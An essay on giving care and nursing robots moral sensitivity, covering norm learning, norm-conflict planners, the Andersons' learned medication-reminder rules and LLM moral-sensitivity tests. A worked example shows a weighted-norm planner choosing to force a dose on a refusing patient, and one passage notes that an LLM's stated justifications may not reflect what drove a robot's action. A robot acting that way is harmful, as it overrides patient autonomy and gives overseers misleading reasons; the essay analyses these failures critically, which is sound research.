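# Building moral sensitivity into robots for eldercare, healthcare and law enforcement, and why folk moral judgment is a hard target

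## What moral sensitivity means for a robot at work among people

Moral sensitivity is the ability to notice which features of a situation matter morally before deciding what to do. Nurses, carers and police officers need it every working day. For about twenty years, philosophers, psychologists and engineers have asked whether the robots that may work beside these professionals could have something like it. The researchers hope to build an artificial moral agent, a machine that represents moral considerations and uses them to choose its actions.

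A patient in compulsory treatment on a hospital ward refuses a medicine that the chief physician has said the patient must take. The nurse on duty is a robot, and according to its medical database the drug is useful but not indispensable. Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues (2023) wrote this story, in *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, for experiments on how people judge human and robot nurses. In the story, the robot can only force the medicine on the patient or defy the doctor and leave the patient alone. A real robot would have at least two other options. It could remind the patient again later, or call the doctor and report both the refusal and the database entry.

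### Noticing, judging, acting and explaining

A robot could easily log the refusal as a failed delivery and try again in ten minutes. That record would be accurate, but it would leave out that a person has said no, that the hospital is already treating this person under compulsion, that the doctor is responsible for the patient's health, and that the order and the database disagree. Without those facts, even a robot that reasons well would not recognize that it faces a moral problem.

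The psychologist James Rest called this first step moral sensitivity. According to *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action* (Jordan, 2007), a review of attempts to measure it, Rest meant an awareness of how one's actions affect others and of the different responses available. He named three other components: moral judgment, which is deciding what course is right; moral motivation, which is putting that course ahead of other aims; and moral character, which is carrying it through. He did not think that they always occur in that order, since making a judgment can lead a person to reexamine the situation.

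In people, noticing a moral issue and judging it are partly separate skills. In one of the oldest tests that Jordan describes, dental students observe a consultation, take the dentist's part, and say what they would recommend and why. Scorers then check whether the student noticed issues such as the patient's competence to decide and understanding of their own condition. Among first-year students, the scores correlated at 0.51 with a standard test of moral judgment. Among third-year students, the correlation was 0.24, too weak to distinguish from chance. People are also not especially good at noticing ethical issues. Viewers of a television report on a hit-and-run accident named, on average, fewer than four of the eleven on the researchers' list.

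Moral judgment is also only loosely tied to action. On figures that Jordan cites, it explains only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation in moral behaviour. *Ethical Challenges and Considerations in Dysphagia Management* (2026), a review of work on patients who have trouble swallowing, found the same gap among speech and language therapists. They recognise dilemmas and reason through them, but there is much less research on how they act on their conclusions. The review suggests that time pressure, hierarchy and fear of lawsuits may be responsible. A robot can have a similar gap if the software that recognises a refusal has no control over the software that moves the arm.

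Rest's notion of moral sensitivity does not fully apply to a machine, because he held that no moral thinking is completely free of feeling. The most common definition in the research literature also includes an emotional response to the people affected. Narrower definitions include only recognition of a moral issue, or recognition together with a sense of how much the issue matters. Writers on robots generally use a narrow definition. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor grants that a robot without empathy would sometimes overlook human needs, and suggests giving it a database of those needs and the behaviour that reveals them. It is an open question whether a list of outward signs would let a robot tell a frightened refusal from a considered one, and this could matter a good deal on the ward.

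Rest's list does not include explaining oneself, but Moor proposes using a robot's explanations to test the abilities that are on it. Because people disagree about ethics, he thinks comparing a robot's decisions with human ones settles little. He finds it more informative to ask for the robot's justifications and see whether they hold up against those of good human decision-makers. This test is weaker now that a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can also plan and explain a robot's actions, can easily produce persuasive justifications. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects that acceptable answers to moral scenarios do not show the understanding or concern that would normally lie behind them. If the robot forces the pill on the patient and then cites beneficence, that reason may have played no part in producing the movement. A justification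 is better evidence when the robot's conduct changes along with its stated reasons.

Researchers have recently begun to test noticing as a separate skill in LLMs. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) first gave six models twelve short moral stories from published collections. Then 590 people compared the models' answers with one another and with those of non-philosophers. Four of the six models did better than the non-philosophers at identifying the morally relevant features. But such stories come with the relevant facts already picked out. When the researchers wrote new scenarios that buried those facts among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people.

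A year later, results looked better on at least one measure. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 cases and asked eight newer models to list the morally relevant features of each, first in a clean version and then with an unrelated story, irrelevant details or an old chat history added. The number of features listed often changed, but their meaning stayed much the same. This tests stability, so a model that overlooked the patient's compulsory status both times would pass. The claim that models do well on the clean cases rests on earlier comparisons with people. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that irrelevant passages, especially negative ones, did affect judgment, leading models to choose less moral actions and to disapprove more of other people's behaviour. The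 two findings are compatible because a model may notice the same considerations with and without a sad story but weigh them differently when it judges. All of these tests give the model a written description, whereas a robot on a ward must first extract the refusal from sound and video.

### What people think is right and what is right

Folk moral judgment is what people without special training say is right, wrong, permissible or blameworthy. A social norm is a shared expectation about how to behave in a given setting, which people uphold through approval and disapproval. The two often agree, but they can conflict. Everyone on a hospital ward may expect nurses to obey the doctor, yet most of them may say, when asked, that obeying a particular order would be wrong. A machine with normative competence could find out which norms hold in a community and act on them.

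A norm conflict arises when no available action satisfies every norm that applies. Laakasuo and colleagues' story is written to create such a conflict, since one ending breaks the norm of following the physician's instructions and the other breaks the norm against forcing treatment on an unwilling person. If the robot can also telephone the doctor, the conflict may disappear, because a robot that calls has so far neither defied the order nor forced treatment on the patient. The conflict returns if the doctor repeats the order or does not answer. Some norm conflicts therefore arise because too few options are considered, and part of moral sensitivity, on Rest's definition, is seeing that there could be more.

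None of this yet settles what the robot ought to do. Kilov and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that tests of moral ability in LLMs tend to conflate predicting people's verdicts with reasoning well about morality. They draw a comparison with mathematics, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would also reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and nobody would call it good at mathematics. The comparison is fair up to a point, but mathematicians can prove that a popular answer is wrong, while moral philosophers have no method that commands the same agreement. Even if we accept that a whole community might be wrong about forced medication, we have no uncontested way to show that it is.

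Medicine has a partial answer in four principles. Laakasuo and colleagues list these as the usual cornerstones of medical and nursing ethics: respect for autonomy, beneficence, avoiding harm, and justice. Patient autonomy is the patient's right to decide about their own treatment, including to refuse it, and beneficence is the duty to act for the patient's good. These two principles conflict in the refused-medicine case, and the list includes no order of priority.

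Moral theories offer ways to rank them. A utilitarian picks the action whose results do the most good overall, even if it leaves one person worse off. A duty-based (or deontological) view holds that some ways of treating people are wrong no matter how much good they do. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that overriding the patient resembles the utilitarian choice and respecting the refusal the duty-based one, provided that the motive for overriding is the patient's long-term welfare. The fit is loose here, because if the drug is not indispensable, a utilitarian who counts the patient's fear and the loss of trust in the ward could well oppose force too.

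### Safe by design, or reasoning about ethics

A hospital might reply that a robot needs no moral theory if its arm is too weak to hold anybody down, because the worst outcome is then impossible. Such a robot would be an implicit ethical agent in Moor's classification, which writers on the subject still use. The lowest category is ethical impact agents, whose actions have good or bad consequences whether or not anyone intended them, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents, the next category, have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. Examples are the alarm that warns a pilot when the plane is too close to the ground and the cash machine that checks the account before paying out. Explicit ethical agents identify and process ethical information about varied situations and work out what to do, including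 when principles conflict. Full ethical agents, of which adult humans are the standard example, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will.

For robots, the important distinction is between implicit and explicit agents. The weak arm makes the machine reliably safe by design, even if the machine can't represent a refusal as a refusal. But it doesn't help the machine choose whether to leave, remind the patient or telephone someone. That choice depends on the drug, the patient and the hour, and a designer can hardly settle all of it in the hardware. Moor therefore recommends aiming for explicit agents, because he thinks full agency is too ambitious for now and built-in safety alone is not enough.

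An early attempt at an explicit agent dealt with almost exactly this case. The philosopher Susan Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson programmed a small humanoid robot, the Nao, to remind patients to take their medicines. According to the trade news site AZoRobotics, the robot weighs the risk of a missed dose against respect for the patient's autonomy, and backs off if the risk is low, as with a painkiller. Missing a dose of a drug that is useful but not indispensable would presumably also be fairly low risk. But a rule that weighs only those two things leaves out the patient's compulsory status and a doctor's insistence. The robot judges only between considerations that its programmers noticed beforehand and chose to represent.

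Misselhorn's *Artificial Moral Agents* compares Moor's types with a scheme by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who treat autonomy and ethical sensitivity as separate scales. An aircraft's autopilot has high autonomy and little or no ethical sensitivity. MedEthEx, a computer program for teaching medical ethics, is the reverse, since it deals with ethical considerations but does nothing on its own. The ward robot becomes worrying when its autonomy exceeds its sensitivity. Even if the two were well matched, that would not settle what the robot should be allowed to do, because being competent to make a decision does not give it the authority to do so. Moor observes that a robot might be perfectly able to choose somebody's next meal, and the person could still justifiably prefer to choose it.

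### What care robots do now, and how much they decide

The robots now in use and on trial are far less advanced than those in the story set in 2035. *Robotics in Elderly Healthcare* (Khaksar, Saplacan and colleagues, 2023) surveyed twenty research projects that ran between 2008 and 2021, and found mostly mobile robots about a metre tall that issued reminders, watched for falls, monitored health, supported movement or carried video calls. Developers have since added foundation models, which are large AI systems, including LLMs, trained on broad collections of text, images or other data.

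Foundation models have changed how care robots talk far more than what they physically do. Qiu, Liu and Hao (2026), in *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care*, find that these models serve mainly for companionship and open conversation. Others coach patients through exercises or therapy, administer cognitive tests, or summarize what a patient says for a clinician. Most run on humanoid or tabletop robots like Pepper and Nao. The model usually sits on top of older control software that developers leave largely unchanged, so the robot can talk fairly freely but has little freedom of movement. Physical help, such as feeding, is rarer, and there the model mostly interprets a person's commands and passes them to a fixed set of robot functions. The review concerns robots built on these models; machines that lift patients or deliver supplies in hospitals are largely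 a separate line of engineering.

Users seem to like the change. In one geriatric day-care unit, a robot's usability score rose from 47.9 to 69.3 out of 100 over successive versions that added a language model. There is still little evidence that such robots improve health or independence. Qiu and colleagues find the safeguards modest: instructions not to give medical advice, approved lists of hospital information, and stock replies when the user's meaning is unclear. Few studies report systematically how the robots fail or how a nurse should step in when the robot is uncertain.

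A present-day robot that met the refusing patient would therefore talk rather than use force. It might ask again, chat about something else, or report the refusal to the doctor. These choices still have moral features. Misselhorn gives similar examples of moral decisions in eldercare, such as how often and how obtrusively a system should remind somebody to take a medicine, and when it should inform relatives or a medical service that something seems wrong. A ninth reminder is a form of pressure, even in a pleasant voice, and a note to the doctor may be a breach of confidence or a duty, depending on what the patient has agreed to. These systems have the most latitude in conversation, so a lack of moral sensitivity would show there first.

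Designers disagree about what standard a robot's conduct should meet. Some want the robot to follow the norms of the people around it. Others would draw its principles from experts, such as medical ethicists, or would start from ordinary people's judgments and correct them towards idealised judgment, meaning what a person would judge if informed, impartial and consistent. The opposing view is that machines should make no moral decisions. The dispute depends on five questions: whether people want the same conduct from a robot as from a human, whether folk moral judgment is consistent enough to encode, whether current systems can learn and apply local norms, whether the power to use force changes the answer (as it may for police robots), and whether regulators can hold machines to social norms at all.

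## The case for following the norms people already hold

People expect a newcomer to a hospital ward to learn how things are done there, and the psychologist Bertram Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz think a robot should do the same. Malle argues in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015) that norms guide people's choices, make conduct predictable and settle who does which job. Even a robot with excellent moral views would be hard to work beside if the nurses could not predict what it would do. Malle also thinks that human behaviour varies too much for programmers to write out every response in advance. The robot therefore has to make some decisions for itself, and norms can guide them.

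Malle says a robot should learn the norms of its community, as most people would say of a newborn child. A narrow role makes this easier, since a robot in a home for old people doesn't need to know how to behave in a kindergarten. But even within one ward, patients, nurses and doctors may expect different things when somebody refuses a pill.

### Five elements of moral competence

Malle and Scheutz (2015), in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, list five elements of moral competence: a system of norms, a moral vocabulary, moral judgment, moral decision and action, and moral communication. They draw the list from what ordinary people expect of one another and do not claim that it captures "true" moral competence. A robot can have some of the elements without the others, and it needs neither consciousness nor a metaphysically free will. Their later *Learning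 How to Behave* treats norms and vocabulary as the constituents of moral competence and the other three as activities.

To have a system of norms, a robot must identify which norms apply in each setting, adjust them when it enters a new one, and rank them. Some norms are concrete rules, such as not eating with one's fingers. These serve broader principles, such as politeness to the elderly, which serve values like respect. Because the ranking shifts with the setting, a fixed list of norms is not enough.

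Moral vocabulary covers norms and people's qualities, violations and violators, and responses such as blame, excuse and forgiveness. A robot needs these words to take instruction and give reasons.

Moral judgment begins with detecting that somebody has broken a norm. To assign blame, the robot must also work out whether the person caused the outcome, meant it, and could have done otherwise. Malle and Scheutz give the example of a woman who takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying. About three-quarters of people judge that she did it intentionally, but that judgment should change if they learn that she forgot to take the shirt off in the fitting room. A ward robot would need the same flexibility to distinguish a nurse who forgot a dose from one who withheld it because the patient refused it. Malle and Scheutz doubt that the robot must feel anything to judge well, though a robot's flat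 remark about somebody hitting a child could upset the people who hear it.

To act morally, a robot must represent its options, look for relevant information, weigh it, and choose a course of action that it can still revise. It must also be able to learn from blame, because blaming a robot is pointless if its behavior won't change.

The last element, communication, includes explanation, which Rest's four components leave out. People expect reasons for an intentional act and causes for an accident. If the robot drops the pills, it can explain that a wheel caught on the bed, but if it withholds them, it has to justify that decision to the ward. Malle and Scheutz add that people will see robots as low in status, so a robot may sometimes have to keep its moral criticism to itself unless safety is at stake. That rule is awkward in the refused-medicine case, where the robot might help most by telling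 the chief physician that the order conflicts with the database.

### How a robot could represent and activate norms

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a given context, provided that enough members of the community follow it and demand that others follow it. The demand is what separates norms from habits. Many people put milk in their coffee, but nobody insists on it, whereas people do insist on queueing. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, write this as a list of five entries:

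N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

S is the community, C is the context and A is the action. D is whether the norm requires or forbids the action, and f is how strongly it does so. One version of the scale runs from −1 for the strictest prohibition, through 0 for something optional, to +1 for the strictest requirement. P is prevalence, or how widely people comply. Strength and prevalence usually rise together, but not always. Staff may still demand a double check of every dose after most of them have stopped doing it at night, and a robot that copied only their behaviour would learn to skip it.

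The context entry matters because many norms are specific to one setting. Malle, Rosen and colleagues showed 80 people pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library and a restaurant, and asked some what one is supposed to do there and others what one is not allowed to do. The researchers then took the ten most common answers to each question for each of eight scenes. Of the 80 requirements, 70 came up in only one scene, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions. In a second study, people recognised the requirements of a scene faster and more reliably than its prohibitions.

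A robot could use cues in a room to activate the right set of norms in two ways. It could collect enough cues (the space, the hour, who is present in what role) to conclude that it is on an evening medicine round, then load the norms for medicine rounds. Or individual features could each activate their own norms, so that a closed curtain activates the norm of asking before entering, without the robot classifying the whole scene. Malle and colleagues suggest combining the two, so that a few norms activated early narrow down the likely context and the robot then looks for further signs that it has guessed correctly.

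Active requirements become goals for the robot's planner, permissions leave existing goals in place, and prohibitions stop a plan. Checking every possible plan against every prohibition would soon take too much computation. The 2019 paper therefore suggests that the robot rely mainly on requirements for guidance and ask for clarification when a goal matches none of its duties. This approach is risky in the refused-medicine case, because giving the medicine matches a duty and the norm that should stop the robot is a prohibition.

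When a robot has no stored norm or scene that fits, Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues (2016) propose in *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* that it reason by analogy. In their example, a kitchen robot that is about to carry a knife to somebody compares its plan with remembered scenes. The closest match, with a similarity score of 0.4465, is a person striking another from behind with a baseball bat, so the robot adds a spoken warning to its plan. The closest match then becomes a person warning others about a hot saucepan, and the robot goes ahead. In the first comparison, however, a surprise bouquet of flowers scored 0.4285. If the bouquet had scored slightly higher than the bat, the robot would have approached with the knife without giving a warning.

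### Learning norms from uncertain evidence

The 2019 paper identifies four kinds of evidence from which people learn norms: explicit instruction, regular patterns of behaviour, the consequences of behaviour, and other people's approval or disapproval. Behaviour alone is ambiguous evidence of a norm. On a hot beach many people eat ice cream and many people queue for it, but only the queueing follows a norm. Consequences help to distinguish the two, since queueing inconveniences the person who waits and benefits others.

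Prohibitions are harder to learn by watching, because someone who obeys one usually does nothing visible. A robot that followed well-behaved nurses on their rounds might see them give medicine to hundreds of patients, but it would never see them hold a patient down. It would have plenty of evidence of the duty to deliver medicine and almost none of the norm against force.

Malle and colleagues accept that robots will not learn enough norms from observation, and they do not want robots to learn by trial and error on people. They recommend programming the robot with an initial set of legal, moral and social norms, which it then extends. The 2020 chapter describes how this would work for a robot nursing assistant. Designers would first collect norms through surveys, training materials, hospital manuals and interviews. A program without a body would then propose actions in described situations,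 and users would correct it. This process would continue in virtual reality before a physical robot entered the ward. Professionals write most manuals and training materials, so even this approach takes some of its norms from experts.

A learning robot also needs to record how sure it is. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, attach an interval [α, β] to each norm. The lower number, α, is the support that the evidence gives the norm. The upper number, β, is 1 minus the support for the norm's being false. An interval of [0, 1] means complete ignorance, while [0.9, 1] means strong evidence in favour. With each observation, the robot updates the lower number as follows:

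new α = p₁ × old α + p₂ × (α given the new observation), where p₁ + p₂ = 1

It updates β in the same way. A large p₁ makes the robot slow to abandon what it has already learned.

The researchers tested the method on answers from an online survey about what is permitted in a library and in a boardroom. Of the respondents, 42 per cent said talking was permissible in the library, and all said it was permissible in the boardroom. In the simulation, two agents moved from one room to the other. One always had its correct location, and its final interval for talking in the library was [0.27, 0.64], which contains the true figure. The other's location was uncertain near the doorway, and it counted what it observed there towards both rooms. Its final interval was [0.57, 0.78], which is narrower, indicating more confidence, but excludes the true figure. A robot that confused voluntary patients with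 patients under compulsion could make the same kind of error. Even the more accurate agent had an easy task, because it received yes-or-no answers and did not have to interpret anyone's behaviour.

### Ranking norms that conflict

In standard logics of obligation, two duties that nobody can fulfil together absurdly make everything obligatory. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, avoid this by letting a robot temporarily suspend a norm in exchange for a penalty. They write each norm as a formula with operators such as "always" and "until", and give it a weight. In their example, a simulated vacuum cleaner has a weight of 40,000 on not injuring people or letting them come to harm, 200 on avoiding damage to itself, 5 on not talking while people are speaking, and 1 on keeping the rooms clean. At each step, the robot chooses which norms to suspend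 and incurs a penalty equal to their combined weights, so breaking a norm for longer adds to the penalty. Its planner searches for the course of action with the lowest expected total.

Suppose the ward robot uses this method, in steps of ten minutes. The patient's refusal, the order on file and the hour activate four norms, with weights invented here for illustration: give an ordered dose when it is due (2), report a refusal to the doctor (2), do not keep asking someone who has answered (1), and do not force treatment on a person who refuses (100). The planner discounts future costs, multiplying them by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay. A norm of weight w that stays suspended indefinitely therefore costs

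w + γw + γ²w + … = w / (1 − γ)

If neither the patient nor the doctor gives way, the totals are as follows.

| What the robot does | Cost per step | Total if γ = 0.95 | Total if γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones the doctor, then waits | 2 | 40 | 200 |
| Phones the doctor and asks the patient again at every step | 3 | 60 | 300 |
| Leaves and tells nobody | 4 | 80 | 400 |
| Forces the dose and reports it | 100, once | 100 | 100 |

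When the discount factor γ is 0.95, the robot phones the doctor and leaves the patient alone, which is probably what many people would want. At 0.99, it uses force, because the small harm of a missed dose, added up over a long future, outweighs the large harm of one assault. The behavior changes at 0.98, even though nobody on the ward has changed their mind about what the robot should do, and no nurse could say what γ should be.

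A designer could prevent this result by giving force a far higher weight, as the vacuum cleaner's norms do for injury, or by letting the duty to give the dose lapse after an hour. Kasenberg and Scheutz's framework also allows the designer to rank the norm against force higher, so that no quantity of lesser violations outweighs it. But each of these choices is a moral decision that the community's norms do not clearly settle. Malle and colleagues report that people largely agree on how to order terms of demand from weak to strong. That agreement supplies a ranking, but the planner needs a number for how many hours of missed medicine are as bad as a minute of restraint.

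The weights could instead be inferred from people's behaviour. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz propose an algorithm that looks for weights that would make demonstrated behaviour close to optimal. This might work on a well-run ward if the nurses faced enough real conflicts between norms to reveal their priorities. On an understaffed ward where nurses sometimes use force to save time, the robot would learn to give too little weight to avoiding force. There is also little evidence that the ranking method matches what a community wants. *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains* reports that the robot's choices in simulated settings agreed with the researchers' own intuitions, which is a useful check on the software but not a survey of a community's norms.

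Explicit norms have one clear advantage over learned habits. A robot that has only learned which action usually earns approval cannot recognise a conflict between norms because, as the 2019 paper points out, it has no representation of them. The robot in the example can tell a nurse that it suspended the order to give the medicine because the norm against force weighed more. If the nurse thinks the weights are wrong, she knows what to change.

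How much of this a robot can do outside a simulation is a separate question. In 2015, Malle and Scheutz thought that mastery of norms was within reach of existing AI in restricted settings such as home care for the elderly. In 2019, Malle, Bello and Scheutz judged that machines could not yet recognise the relations between people, roles and actions that define a context. AI has changed greatly since then, and tests of LLMs on social norms are now relevant.

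### The argument from public acceptance

People who care only about outcomes still have a reason to consult common norms, the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan argues in an interview summarised in the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* (2019). New machines need public trust, and even a minor offence against people's moral intuitions may delay their adoption. If self-driving cars could save thousands of lives, delaying them would mean more deaths, so a strict utilitarian should want cars that people will accept. According to the Institute, Rahwan and his colleagues Jean-François Bonnefon and Azim Shariff call this problem "the social dilemma of autonomous vehicles", and it may extend to other uses of AI.

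The argument is sound, but it supports only a limited concession. If a robot designed around people's intuitions does nine-tenths as much good per patient as the best available design, it does more good overall only if it reaches at least about 11 per cent more patients than that design would. The utilitarian should ignore an intuition when respecting it would greatly reduce the good a robot does and few people would reject the robot for ignoring it.

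The argument is also weaker for care robots than for cars. It relies on the harm that delay would do, but the benefits of care robots are still largely unproven, and if they are small, waiting would do little harm. And the people who can reject a robot are not always the people it affects. A hospital buys the machine, and a patient in compulsory treatment cannot choose another ward. If managers and voters were comfortable with forced medication, an argument from acceptance would not protect the patient.

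Even where everyone affected has a say, acceptance is a reason to study folk moral judgment, but it does not show that the judgment is correct. A designer can take people's intuitions into account without thinking them right. Coggins and Steinert (2023), in *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, dispute the common assumption that norms represent good behaviour, and their objection applies to Malle and Scheutz as well. Malle and Scheutz are better placed to answer it, because they never claimed that a community's norms are true, and the benefit of being predictable to one's colleagues does not depend on whether they are. But predictability is a weak defence for a robot that physically restrains someone.

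Acceptance may also change with experience. The Institute notes that reflection and cultural change have altered moral intuitions before. Malle and Scheutz cite a study in which toddlers at a child-care centre at first responded to a robot very differently from how they responded to other children, but treated it as a peer after a few months. This is thin evidence that adults would come to approve of a robot's moral choices, since the study concerns only how toddlers behave towards a robot. If adults did adapt, an intuition that blocks a design today might be gone in five years, and a designer who cared only about outcomes would have less reason to build around it.

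Rahwan's argument is a good reply here, because people can get used to robots only if they first accept them, so the earliest robots have to be acceptable to people who aren't yet used to them. Malle and Scheutz can add that their robot would keep updating its norms as the community changed. Familiarity could also make people less permissive. People on a ward who had seen a robot ignore a refusal might demand stricter limits than anyone had thought to ask for at the start.

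## The case for principles drawn from expert judgment

Michael and Susan Anderson think a robot should act only on principles that ethicists agree on. They would not ask the people on a ward, or the general public, how a robot should treat a patient. In a 2011 passage that Hooker and Kim quote in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), the Andersons wrote that ordinary people are unlikely to be the best judges of ethical dilemmas, because judging them well takes expertise that comes from long thought.

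Drawing principles from expert judgment requires ethicists to agree, but they have a reputation for disagreeing. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, reply that ethicists do agree about many particular cases, both on which features matter and on what to do. They also expect more agreement about how machines should treat people than about how people should treat one another. In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson add that ethics looks more divided than it is because hard cases get most of the discussion. The Andersons would not let a machine decide cases on which ethicists disagree.

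Agreement on moral principles is easier to reach when a robot has a narrow job. Nobody has yet found principles for human life in general that everybody accepts, as Anderson and Anderson (2010) concede in *Robot be good*, but a machine that reminds people to take their pills needs a principle only for giving those reminders.

### How the Andersons turn cases into a rule

The method starts from the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of prima facie duties, which bind us unless a weightier duty overrides them. People should keep their promises, for example, but not when breaking a trivial one would prevent serious harm. Ross had no general rule for deciding which duty takes priority, and relied on the convictions of thoughtful people about each case. The Andersons give such convictions to a learning program, which infers a rule from them.

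Their first program, which Anderson, Anderson and Armen presented in *MedEthEx* (2006), dealt with a single dilemma in which a patient refuses a treatment and a health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. Forcing treatment was not an option. According to Hooker and Kim, the Andersons took the correct answers from the work of the biomedical ethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. The resulting principle was that a health worker should challenge a decision that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would do any harm or sacrifice a large benefit. Anderson and Anderson then applied the approach to eldercare in *ETHEL* (2008), and by 2010 a learned principle guided their Nao robot, which reminded people to take their medicine.

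GenEth is a general version of the same method. An ethicist describes a dilemma with two possible actions and names the features that matter, such as harm or respect for autonomy. Each feature corresponds to a duty to minimise or maximise it. The ethicist scores both actions on every duty, with positive whole numbers for satisfying the duty and negative ones for violating it. The program then subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one. It also reverses the signs of these differences to get an example of a wrong verdict.

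The program learns through inductive logic programming, which infers logical rules from examples. It starts with a rule under which any action counts as preferable to any other. It then raises the minimum difference required on each duty until the rule no longer produces any wrong verdicts. If the stricter rule fails to cover one of the agreed cases, the program adds an alternative clause that covers it.

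Anderson and Anderson demonstrate this with a car that can take control from its driver. In one case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the ethicist says the car should not interfere. Not interfering and taking control score the same on preventing a collision and staying in lane, but not interfering scores 2 higher on respecting the driver's autonomy. The single condition that the difference on autonomy be at least −1 is enough to separate this verdict from its reverse.

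Then the ethicist enters a case in which a driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead, and judges that the car should take over. The differences are (0, 2, −2), which the existing condition rules out. The program therefore produces a rule with two clauses, under which an action is preferable if its difference on lane-keeping is at least 1, or if its differences on lane-keeping and autonomy are both at least −1.

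When two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program detects the contradiction, and the ethicist has to name a feature that distinguishes the cases or widen the scale. The Andersons do not use weighted sums like those in Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner. They say they proved in earlier work that such weights cannot capture how duties interact. Their clauses can also be traced to the cases they came from, so a nurse who asks why the robot emailed the doctor could see which precedent it relied on.

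### A missed dose in numbers

Before the Andersons' Nao robot begins work, an overseer, usually a physician, enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could do, and how long that harm would take to occur. The overseer also enters the greatest benefit expected from the drug and how long it would take to lose that benefit. The robot recalculates its scores as time passes. It can remind the patient, bring the medicine, and email the overseer.

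Anderson and Anderson give the rule that GenEth learned for choosing between notifying the overseer and not notifying. With Δ standing for the score of notifying minus the score of not notifying, the robot may notify if

Δharm ≥ 1, or
Δbenefit ≥ 3, or
Δharm ≥ −1 and Δbenefit ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1

The scores are invented for illustration and listed in the order harm, benefit, autonomy. Harm and autonomy are scored from −1 to 1, and benefit from −2 to 2. "Harm" means the duty to minimise harm, so a higher score is better. In the table, when the robot does not notify, it reminds the patient again.

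| What is at stake | Remind again | Notify | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little comfort | (0, −1, 1) | (0, 1, −1) | (0, 2, −2) | Remind again |
| A little comfort and some risk of harm | (−1, −1, 1) | (0, 1, −1) | (1, 2, −2) | Tie |
| Harm that a nurse could prevent | (−1, −1, 1) | (1, 1, −1) | (2, 2, −2) | Notify |
| A large benefit, but no harm | (0, −2, 1) | (0, 2, −1) | (0, 4, −2) | Notify |

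The robot applies the rule in both directions. In the top row, notifying fails all three clauses, while reversing the signs gives (0, −2, 2), which satisfies the last clause, so reminding is preferable. In the row below, notifying satisfies the clause on harm, but the reversed differences, (−1, −2, 2), also satisfy the rule, so each action counts as preferable to the other. The Andersons treat equally preferable actions as interchangeable, so the robot could do either.

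Anderson and Anderson describe how this might look in a care home. A resident who is busy talking tells the robot that he will take his medicine later, and the robot accepts the delay because little is at stake. Once he is due to be in considerable pain soon without the drug, according to the doctor's instructions, the robot reminds him again. He ignores it, so the robot explains the problem and, getting no answer, goes to find a nurse.

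The patient in compulsory treatment is refusing a drug that is useful but not indispensable, which looks most like the top row. The robot would therefore remind the patient again without notifying the doctor. The Andersons count reporting a refusal as a harm to the patient's autonomy, whereas it was a duty in the earlier example with Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner. But the Andersons assume a competent adult, and a patient under compulsion may not be competent to decide. The reminder rule has no score for competence, though the older MedEthEx principle included a check on whether the decision was fully autonomous.

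A care robot also has to choose among more than two actions. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, applied the method to a simulated robot and a real one. The Andersons' later design scores six actions, including charging the battery and looking for a task, on seven duties. In one example, warning a person scores −1 on respect for autonomy and notifying the overseer scores −2. The robot ranks all six actions and takes the best, so it can act on ethical grounds to help somebody as well as to avoid doing harm.

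### Rules with exceptions

Experts can also write the rules themselves. A group at the University of York does this for what it calls social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. In *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) start from broad principles such as privacy and autonomy and ask what each implies for a particular robot's capabilities. Specialists such as lawyers and ethicists then agree on default rules and add exceptions that begin with "unless".

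One of the group's examples is a robot that helps people dress. When the user asks it to open the curtains, it should open them unless the user is undressed, in which case it should refuse and explain why. But if the undressed user is highly distressed, it should open them anyway. The default follows the user's wishes, the first exception protects privacy, and the second puts relief from distress above privacy. A care worker could read this rule and object to any part of it, which would be much harder with a table of duty scores.

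Exceptions multiply, and people are bad at spotting how they interact. The York group therefore translates the rules into a formal language and uses software to search for conflicts, where a robot could not obey two rules at once, and for redundant rules, which add nothing to the others. An invented rule set for the ward robot contains one of each:

1. When a patient refuses a drug, tell the doctor within 30 minutes, unless the drug is inessential and the patient has asked for privacy.
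2. When a patient asks for privacy about a refusal, do not tell the doctor.
3. When a patient refuses an essential drug, tell the doctor within an hour.

Rules 1 and 2 conflict if a patient refuses an essential drug and asks for privacy. The experts could fix this by adding "unless the drug is essential" to rule 2. Rule 3 is redundant, because a robot that obeys rule 1 will already have told the doctor within half an hour.

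The software can find these faults before a robot reaches a patient, but it cannot detect a rule that is consistent and wrong. A rule set requiring the robot to force every ordered dose on every patient would pass the check for conflicts, so the moral quality of the rules depends on the people who write them.

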